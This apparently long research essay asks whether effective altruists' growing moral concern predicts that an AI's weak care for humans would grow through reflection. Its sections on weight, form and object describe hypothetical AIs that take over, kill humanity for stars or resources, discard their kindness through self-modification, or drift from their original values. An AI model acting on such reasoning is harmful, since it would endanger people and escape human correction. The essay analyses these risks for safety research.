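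Other groups have reasoned about morality together and reached different conclusions from effective altruists. In the 1950s, admirers of the novelist Ayn Rand met at her New York apartment to discuss her philosophy, which holds that people should live for their own sake and have no duty to sacrifice themselves for others. Like effective altruists, they had clever friends, hostile critics and reputations to lose, but nobody seems to cite them as a precedent for how an AI's kindness will develop.

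How much this matters depends on how many groups people had to choose from. Suppose concern grows strongly in 30% of reflective groups if reflection tends to amplify care, and in 10% if it doesn't. If someone had picked out effective altruism in 2009, before anyone knew how it would turn out, its growth in concern would count three to one in favour of amplification and raise a 20% probability to 43%. But if people looked over ten groups afterwards and picked one in which concern had grown, they learned only that there was at least one. That is fairly likely either way, and the ratio falls to

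(1 − 0.7¹⁰)/(1 − 0.9¹⁰),

or about 1.5. With twenty groups it falls to 1.14, and the 20% rises only to 22%.

Christiano answered a similar objection about humanity as a whole, that humans may expect kindness from AIs only because humans happened to end up kind. This would be like firing at a barn and then painting a target around the hole. Christiano replies that any species about to build a powerful AI would want to know whether it would be kind, so humans didn't choose the question to suit themselves. That seems right about humanity, but the reply doesn't carry over to effective altruism, since people ask about the movement largely because of how it turned out.

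### Human minds and other minds

Effective altruists are all human, so their history may not predict how an AI's values would change. In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some people become kinder as they learn more, and that wiser people may do so more often, but they deny that this is a law for all minds. A serial killer who becomes more intelligent and disciplined will probably just become more dangerous. When people resolve an inner conflict between spite and harmony in favour of harmony, they draw on other human motives. An AI's conflicts might be between stranger drives, such as whatever leads a chatbot to inflame a user's psychosis and whatever leads it to make things up, and it would have to resolve them using other drives that are just as strange.

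To include this objection in the calculation, suppose there is a 20% chance that reflection amplifies weak care in minds generally, a 30% chance that it does so only in humans, and a 50% chance that it does neither. The movement's history is 1.5 times as likely if reflection amplifies weak care in humans, whether or not it does so in other minds. The three probabilities then become 24%, 36% and 40%. The chance of amplification in an AI rises by four points instead of seven, because the history is just as likely if only humans have this tendency.

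Christiano thinks humans are less special than this suggests. He reads Yudkowsky as arguing that human kindness came from a long list of accidents, such as needing to trade favours and using empathy to predict other people, so a mind with a different past would be unlikely to have it. But Christiano argues that if many separate factors each add some kindness, another mind will probably have some such factors too. If there were ten independent factors, each present in half of all minds, fewer than one mind in 1,000 would have none.

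Christiano did find one opposing argument compelling. Evolution shaped human motives before people were clever enough to do without kindness, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes more capable. If kindness were a serious handicap in training, enough training would remove it. He doubts that a tiny amount of kindness would be much of a handicap. Still, AIs differ here from effective altruists, whose brains nobody retrained while they reflected. A developer could train away an AI's conclusions between rounds of reflection without ever having looked at them.

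Effective altruists also learned a lot as they reflected on their values, but their reasoning ability stayed about the same. An AI's abilities might grow enormously while it reflects, and there is not yet an example, from the movement or anywhere else, of a mind that stayed kind through such growth.

### Models that have read the movement's writings

Asking AI models what they conclude may not get around the shortage of examples, because their answers often draw on the movement's own ideas. In May 2026, a writer on the movement's online forum asked ten configurations of seven leading models where they would give some money if they had it. Five cited effective-altruist principles, unprompted, as the basis for their answers, two of them by name. Two more drew on the movement's organisations or methods. The other three showed no explicit sign of its influence, though all three put global health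 first or second.

The writer also asked which jobs are morally best. Seven of the ten based their answers on the movement's principles, and seven ranked work on catastrophic AI risk first, second or tied for second. Only three of the ten mentioned animal welfare when asked about money, though effective altruists would give animals about a quarter of the movement's resources.

Five days later the writer added a caveat that the results depended more on wording than they had first appeared to. The writer's mother, who gives mainly to local and Catholic charities, had asked the free versions of three chatbots what they would do with some money. Claude's answer still followed the movement's principles, ChatGPT's only cited some of its work, and Gemini's showed no trace of it. ChatGPT's answer changed mostly because she used the free version and partly because of the wording. Another reader gave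 Gemini a message from a parent who had just taken a son to hospital and wanted to help families with fewer options, and its answers contained nothing like effective altruism.

The writer thought the movement's answers to some very broad moral questions had become a sort of common sense. That may be so, but few people ask where to give money before they have a cause in mind. One reader guessed that effective altruists, or people close to them, had written much of the careful text on that question. If so, a model that gave the most common answer would sound like an effective altruist without having reflected.

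Agreement of this kind is therefore very weak confirmation. Suppose a model would agree with the movement 90% of the time if good reflection led to the movement's conclusions, and 85% of the time if the model was only repeating its training text. Its agreement would raise the 27% from the first calculation to about 28%. Asking 10,000 copies would hardly help, because they were all trained on the same text.

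Removing the words "effective altruism" from the training data wouldn't solve the problem either. The data would still include Bentham, Singer and everyone who has argued with them. When a model argues from one oiled bird to many thousands, it may be recalling Soares's essay, and its written reasoning could look the same if it had worked out the argument independently.

Contamination makes the movement less useful as a sample, but it also gives the movement some influence over the outcome. An AI will have read thousands of discussions of the child in the pond before it starts to reflect. The movement's writings could therefore help to amplify an AI's weak care, even though the movement's history provides too little evidence to predict this. However, most people who know the pond argument give about what they would have given anyway, so an AI might know it without caring more.

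### Weight

By crude estimates, the average weight of members' care grew to between 1.5 and 5 times its starting level. It isn't obvious that growth on this scale would matter in an AI.

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and require it to give up well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Keeping people only as digital copies of their brains might require it to give up about a trillionth.

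Suppose an AI's weight on human survival lies between a trillionth and a thousandth, with each of the nine factors of ten in that range equally likely. Growth by a factor of five covers about 0.7 of a factor of ten, so if the AI would spare humanity above some threshold well inside the range, the chance that this growth lifts its weight past the threshold is about 0.7/9, or 8%. In the other 92% of cases, the AI would have spared humanity without the growth or still wouldn't with it. Someone who goes from giving the American average of about 2% of their income to giving half increases their giving 25-fold, and growth of that size would lift the AI's weight past the threshold about 16% of the time.

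Reflection might multiply an AI's care by a million. The movement's history can't show whether that happens, because a person who starts by giving 2% of their income can increase that share at most 50-fold.

How much the AI cares at the start is therefore likely to matter more than how much its care grows, and people disagree widely about the starting level. Greenblatt thinks it about 85% likely that an AI that had taken over would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, including motives that come from trading with others who care about humans. He puts the chance of a motive larger than a thousandth at perhaps 30%. A reader who commented on the notes put the chance of an AI getting a suitable motive from training at only about 1%.

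Greenblatt also sees about a 20% chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough, which brings the 85% down to roughly 70%. One of his reasons is that agents often neglect tiny priorities. Human organisations, for example, almost never do very cheap good deeds unrelated to their work. Reflection could help by making the AI notice a preference it already had, even if it didn't strengthen that preference. Effective altruists are good at noticing such preferences. Many had never stopped to think about parasitic worms or battery cages, though they weren't indifferent to them.

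Humans might not benefit from reflection that amplified every small preference equally. In the comments on Soares's essay *Cosmopolitan values don’t come free*, one participant asks why an AI that gave a trillionth of its concern to protecting weak agents wouldn't give another trillionth to enjoying its enemies' suffering. Christiano agrees that an AI could have preferences about humans that conflict with what humans want. He was arguing only against the idea that it would be indifferent to them.

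Effective altruists presumably had petty and cruel impulses, like other people. They built on their concern for others rather than those impulses because they already wanted to be better people. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI that doesn't care about human welfare probably won't want to care about it either. But an AI that has learned weak care from human writing might also have learned the wish to be better, since people often write about it. The movement's history doesn't show how likely that is, because nearly everyone in it had the wish from the start.

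### Form

Reflection changed the form of care in effective altruists' arguments more than in their practice, since most donors stopped at a customary share of their income. An AI that followed the arguments but not the donors' example could end up with linear care, under which giving humans a small weight may leave them with nothing.

An AI can also care enough about people to spare them when that means giving up a little, but not when it means giving up a lot. A commenter on the Redwood Research notes imagines an AI that loses one unit of value for each living human it kills and gains 1,000 units from each star it uses for its own purposes. This AI wouldn't kill eight billion people for the Sun, or even for a million stars, but it would for more than eight million. The commenter offered it as an example of an AI that would give up a little to spare humanity. However, a billionth of the stars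 within reach might be about 100 billion, a galaxy's worth. If sparing people meant giving up that many stars, this AI would kill them. It would do the same for a trillionth, or 100 million stars.

No effective altruist has ever faced a trade like that. A donor choosing between malaria nets and cage-free campaigns is moving a few thousand dollars between good causes, and can switch back next year. Killing everyone can't be undone, so repeated reflection is dangerous for an AI in a way it never was for the movement. Suppose an AI has a 99% chance of deciding to spare humanity each time it considers the question afresh. The chance that it does so in all of 100 independent reconsiderations is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

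A rule that the AI doesn't keep reconsidering would avoid this. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith argues that a safe AI's most important motives are to reject rogue behaviour. These motives apply mainly to what the AI does, not to the future it wants to bring about. He thinks this leaves much more room for error in its other values. For example, an AI with a fixed rule against killing people could be wrong about how much they matter without anyone dying as a result.

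The movement's experience with rules such as the one against doing harm for the greater good is mixed. Careful reasoning about consequences tends to turn a rule into one more consideration to weigh. This rule came to seem so important because of the FTX disaster, not because of a better argument. An AI can read about the collapse, but if it reflects alone, it won't have trusted someone who reasoned as it does and then watched the money disappear.

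### Object

The most direct argument about how reflection affects kindness concerns what the kindness is directed at. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, debated this with Christiano in 2023. Habryka thinks it's plausible, though unlikely, that an AI about as capable as a human would care about existing people's preferences. He expects that care to change beyond recognition as the AI becomes more powerful and revises its concepts.

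Habryka compares it to how people stopped believing in gods. Someone in the distant past might have been shocked to learn that future people would do nothing for the spirits that make plants grow. Those future people do nothing because they no longer think "spirit" picks out anything real, not because they have become callous. Habryka suspects that the concepts of "existing", "agent" and "preference" could be abandoned in the same way. An AI might decide that a preference for beings who happened to be alive in 2022 was arbitrary, and give its consideration instead to beings that could exist. Or it might become attached to an idealised version of humanity that no living person resembles. He thinks it more likely than not that he would stop giving special consideration to beings who happen to exist now.

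Christiano took this as a prediction about people, and he doubts that humans, given enough time to think, would eliminate 99% of their kindness to existing beings in favour of something more impartial. Greenblatt also finds this implausible. He would accept his own copies being switched off if he concluded on reflection that the resources could do more good, but that is because he already agrees to it. He expects that he and most other people would still keep alive anyone who wanted to live.

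Habryka replied that this missed his point, since what it means to respect someone's preferences is likely to change. But Greenblatt's test is simpler, because an AI can notice that eight billion people are asking it not to kill them without having a full theory of preferences. Habryka's argument is stronger for rats, which he uses as an example because he doesn't really know what it means for a rat to want something.

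Someone can also care about a creature without caring whether creatures like it continue to exist. Another participant in the thread under *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* loathes factory farming and would spend a large part of their own resources to end it, but wouldn't mind a future with no chickens. Most people who campaign for hens probably hold a similar view. This attitude is good for the hens that exist, provided nobody brings about the chickenless future by killing them. An AI with a similar attitude to humans might treat living people very well and not mind if they were the last generation.

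Christiano makes one exception to his optimism. He finds it plausible that some utilitarians, at least before further reflection, would help humans in a way that most humans would consider as bad as murder. He thinks this is unusual, because most people would ask first. But utilitarians are far more common in effective altruism than in the general public, so the exception is especially likely to apply to effective altruists, the group whose concern grew most.

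Habryka uses the movement as evidence for his side. He observes that many effective altruists sincerely endorse views such as hedonic utilitarianism, which counts only pleasure and suffering, and the reflection that led them there horrifies him. It didn't horrify them, or they would have stopped. Carlsmith describes a tendency in thinking about AI risk to see more and more agents, including other humans, as unsafe to trust with reshaping the universe according to the values they would hold on reflection. If Habryka is right about other humans, even an AI that reflected exactly as effective altruists did would not reassure him much.

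Members' stated priorities fit Christiano's side better. After years of argument, they would still have given the largest share of the movement's resources to people alive now, though that share was smaller among the most engaged members. Very few can have wanted to replace existing people with happier ones. But no effective altruist had the power to do that, and anyone who proposed it would have horrified their friends. The record shows that reflection can add new objects of care without removing the old ones, but it comes from conditions in which removing them was never a realistic option.

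### Distortion, and whether kindness would protect itself

Yudkowsky and Soares argue on the If Anyone Builds It site that an AI could care a little about humans and still do terrible things to them, because its stronger preferences would distort that care. They imagine an AI that shares every human value except the liking for novelty. It might give people the same perfect day over and over forever. They don't expect this outcome, but use it to show how much damage one missing value could do. An AI with weak care would be missing far more, or would have other wants that outweighed its care.

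They also doubt that an AI would come to care a little about whatever it reads about. They guess that this tendency is a human quirk, perhaps related to peer pressure and humanity's tribal past. If so, effective altruists came to care about more causes partly because of the people around them, and an AI without such peers would have less reason to take up a cause just because someone had described it.

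Even if training left an AI with a little kindness, that kindness might not last. In *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares use curiosity as an example. Curiosity is a rough guide to which information is worth having. An AI that could calculate this directly, and didn't value being curious, might remove the impulse as obsolete. They think an AI could remove its kindness for the same kind of reason.

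Effective altruists did something similar and kept their kindness. Daniel's pity for one bird was a rough guide to how much the birds mattered, and he overruled it with arithmetic. He kept caring because he valued the birds, and the pity was only his way of noticing them. An AI's kindness might have begun only as a way to earn good ratings, and might not outlast them. But Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people sometimes grow attached to things that began as a means to an end, such as the familiar drive to a grocery store. Nobody knows whether training can make an AI attached to kindness in the same way.

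The best reply to this pessimism is that an agent can influence its own reflection. One participant in the 2023 thread argues that agents won't go through a process if they foresee that the result will horrify them. An AI that starts with any kindness would therefore try to steer its development towards something recognisably kind. Another participant adds that a nice person isn't trying to be as nice as possible, and could also be nice in how they revise their values. This seems to fit effective altruists, who mostly noticed when an argument was leading to a monstrous conclusion and looked for a way to avoid it.

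Habryka answered that he expects he would be horrified but the AI wouldn't, because it won't share his assumptions about which changes are acceptable. The reply he was answering also depends on the AI foreseeing where its changes will lead. The AI might approve of every small step and still end up somewhere its original self would have refused to go. Soares worries that an AI granting people's wishes could lead them astray in the same way.

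An AI could guard against this by comparing each change with its original values, not just the values it held a moment earlier. It could also make binding promises or trades before it starts reflecting. Greenblatt expects many agents to do this, so that preferences that reflection would have removed still have some influence afterwards. He thinks this is probably unwise for the agents, but it could greatly benefit anyone they had promised not to kill.

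But an AI that cares only weakly about people has only a weak reason to take these precautions. A parent who loves their children would refuse a pill that would end that love, even if it made the rest of their life pleasant. Someone mildly fond of pigeons might take a pill that cured their asthma but ended their interest in pigeons. Effective altruists who steered their reflection away from monstrous conclusions were mostly more like the parent, because they already cared a good deal about people.

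Luck could also matter more for an AI than for the movement. Yudkowsky and Soares know several people who trace their adult philosophy to a single thought they had at about age six. In a movement of thousands, accidents like that partly cancel out. But if developers run 10,000 copies of an AI that has had such a thought, every copy starts with the resulting philosophy.

### What each check did, and what would change without it

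The table below lists the effect that each check probably had in the movement and what an AI would lose without it. The entries for the movement are judgements, and the evidence is strongest for peers and weakest for reputation. The entries for AIs are mostly inferences, since present models have reflected only for short periods. They assume that nobody supplies a substitute, such as human critics or a different model.

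| Check | Weight in the movement | Form in the movement | Object in the movement | An AI reflecting alone | An AI reflecting as many copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer disagreement | Friends' example probably raised giving towards a tenth of income, then held it there | Kept members divided over risk neutrality, so no single rule won | Exposed inconsistencies and kept several causes alive | Could miss simple errors and kinder options; has nobody to compare its generosity with | Would catch random slips but keep shared errors; discussion may produce a utilitarian boost |
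| Public criticism | Little visible effect, since critics mostly corrected facts and estimates | Strengthened warnings against maximising, mainly after FTX | Little visible effect, though slow influence is hard to trace | Would have old criticism from its training data but no answer to new plans; form and object most at risk | Copies could play the critic but would tend to accept the same premises |
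| Reputational cost | Approval within the movement may have supported giving; public disapproval hardly reduced it | Discouraged acting on extreme conclusions, right or wrong | Probably slowed open concern for insects and digital minds | Weak care would have to restrain it unaided once nobody could punish harm | Copies that shared its indifference would have no reason to punish harm |
| Limited time and attention | Held weight down, because jobs, families and tiredness competed with it | Left most people with a fixed share for others instead of a straight line | Delayed the spread of concern to stranger recipients | Could follow a bad argument to its end, or give humans almost no thought at all | Could do either much faster, and would meet more unsound arguments that look flawless |
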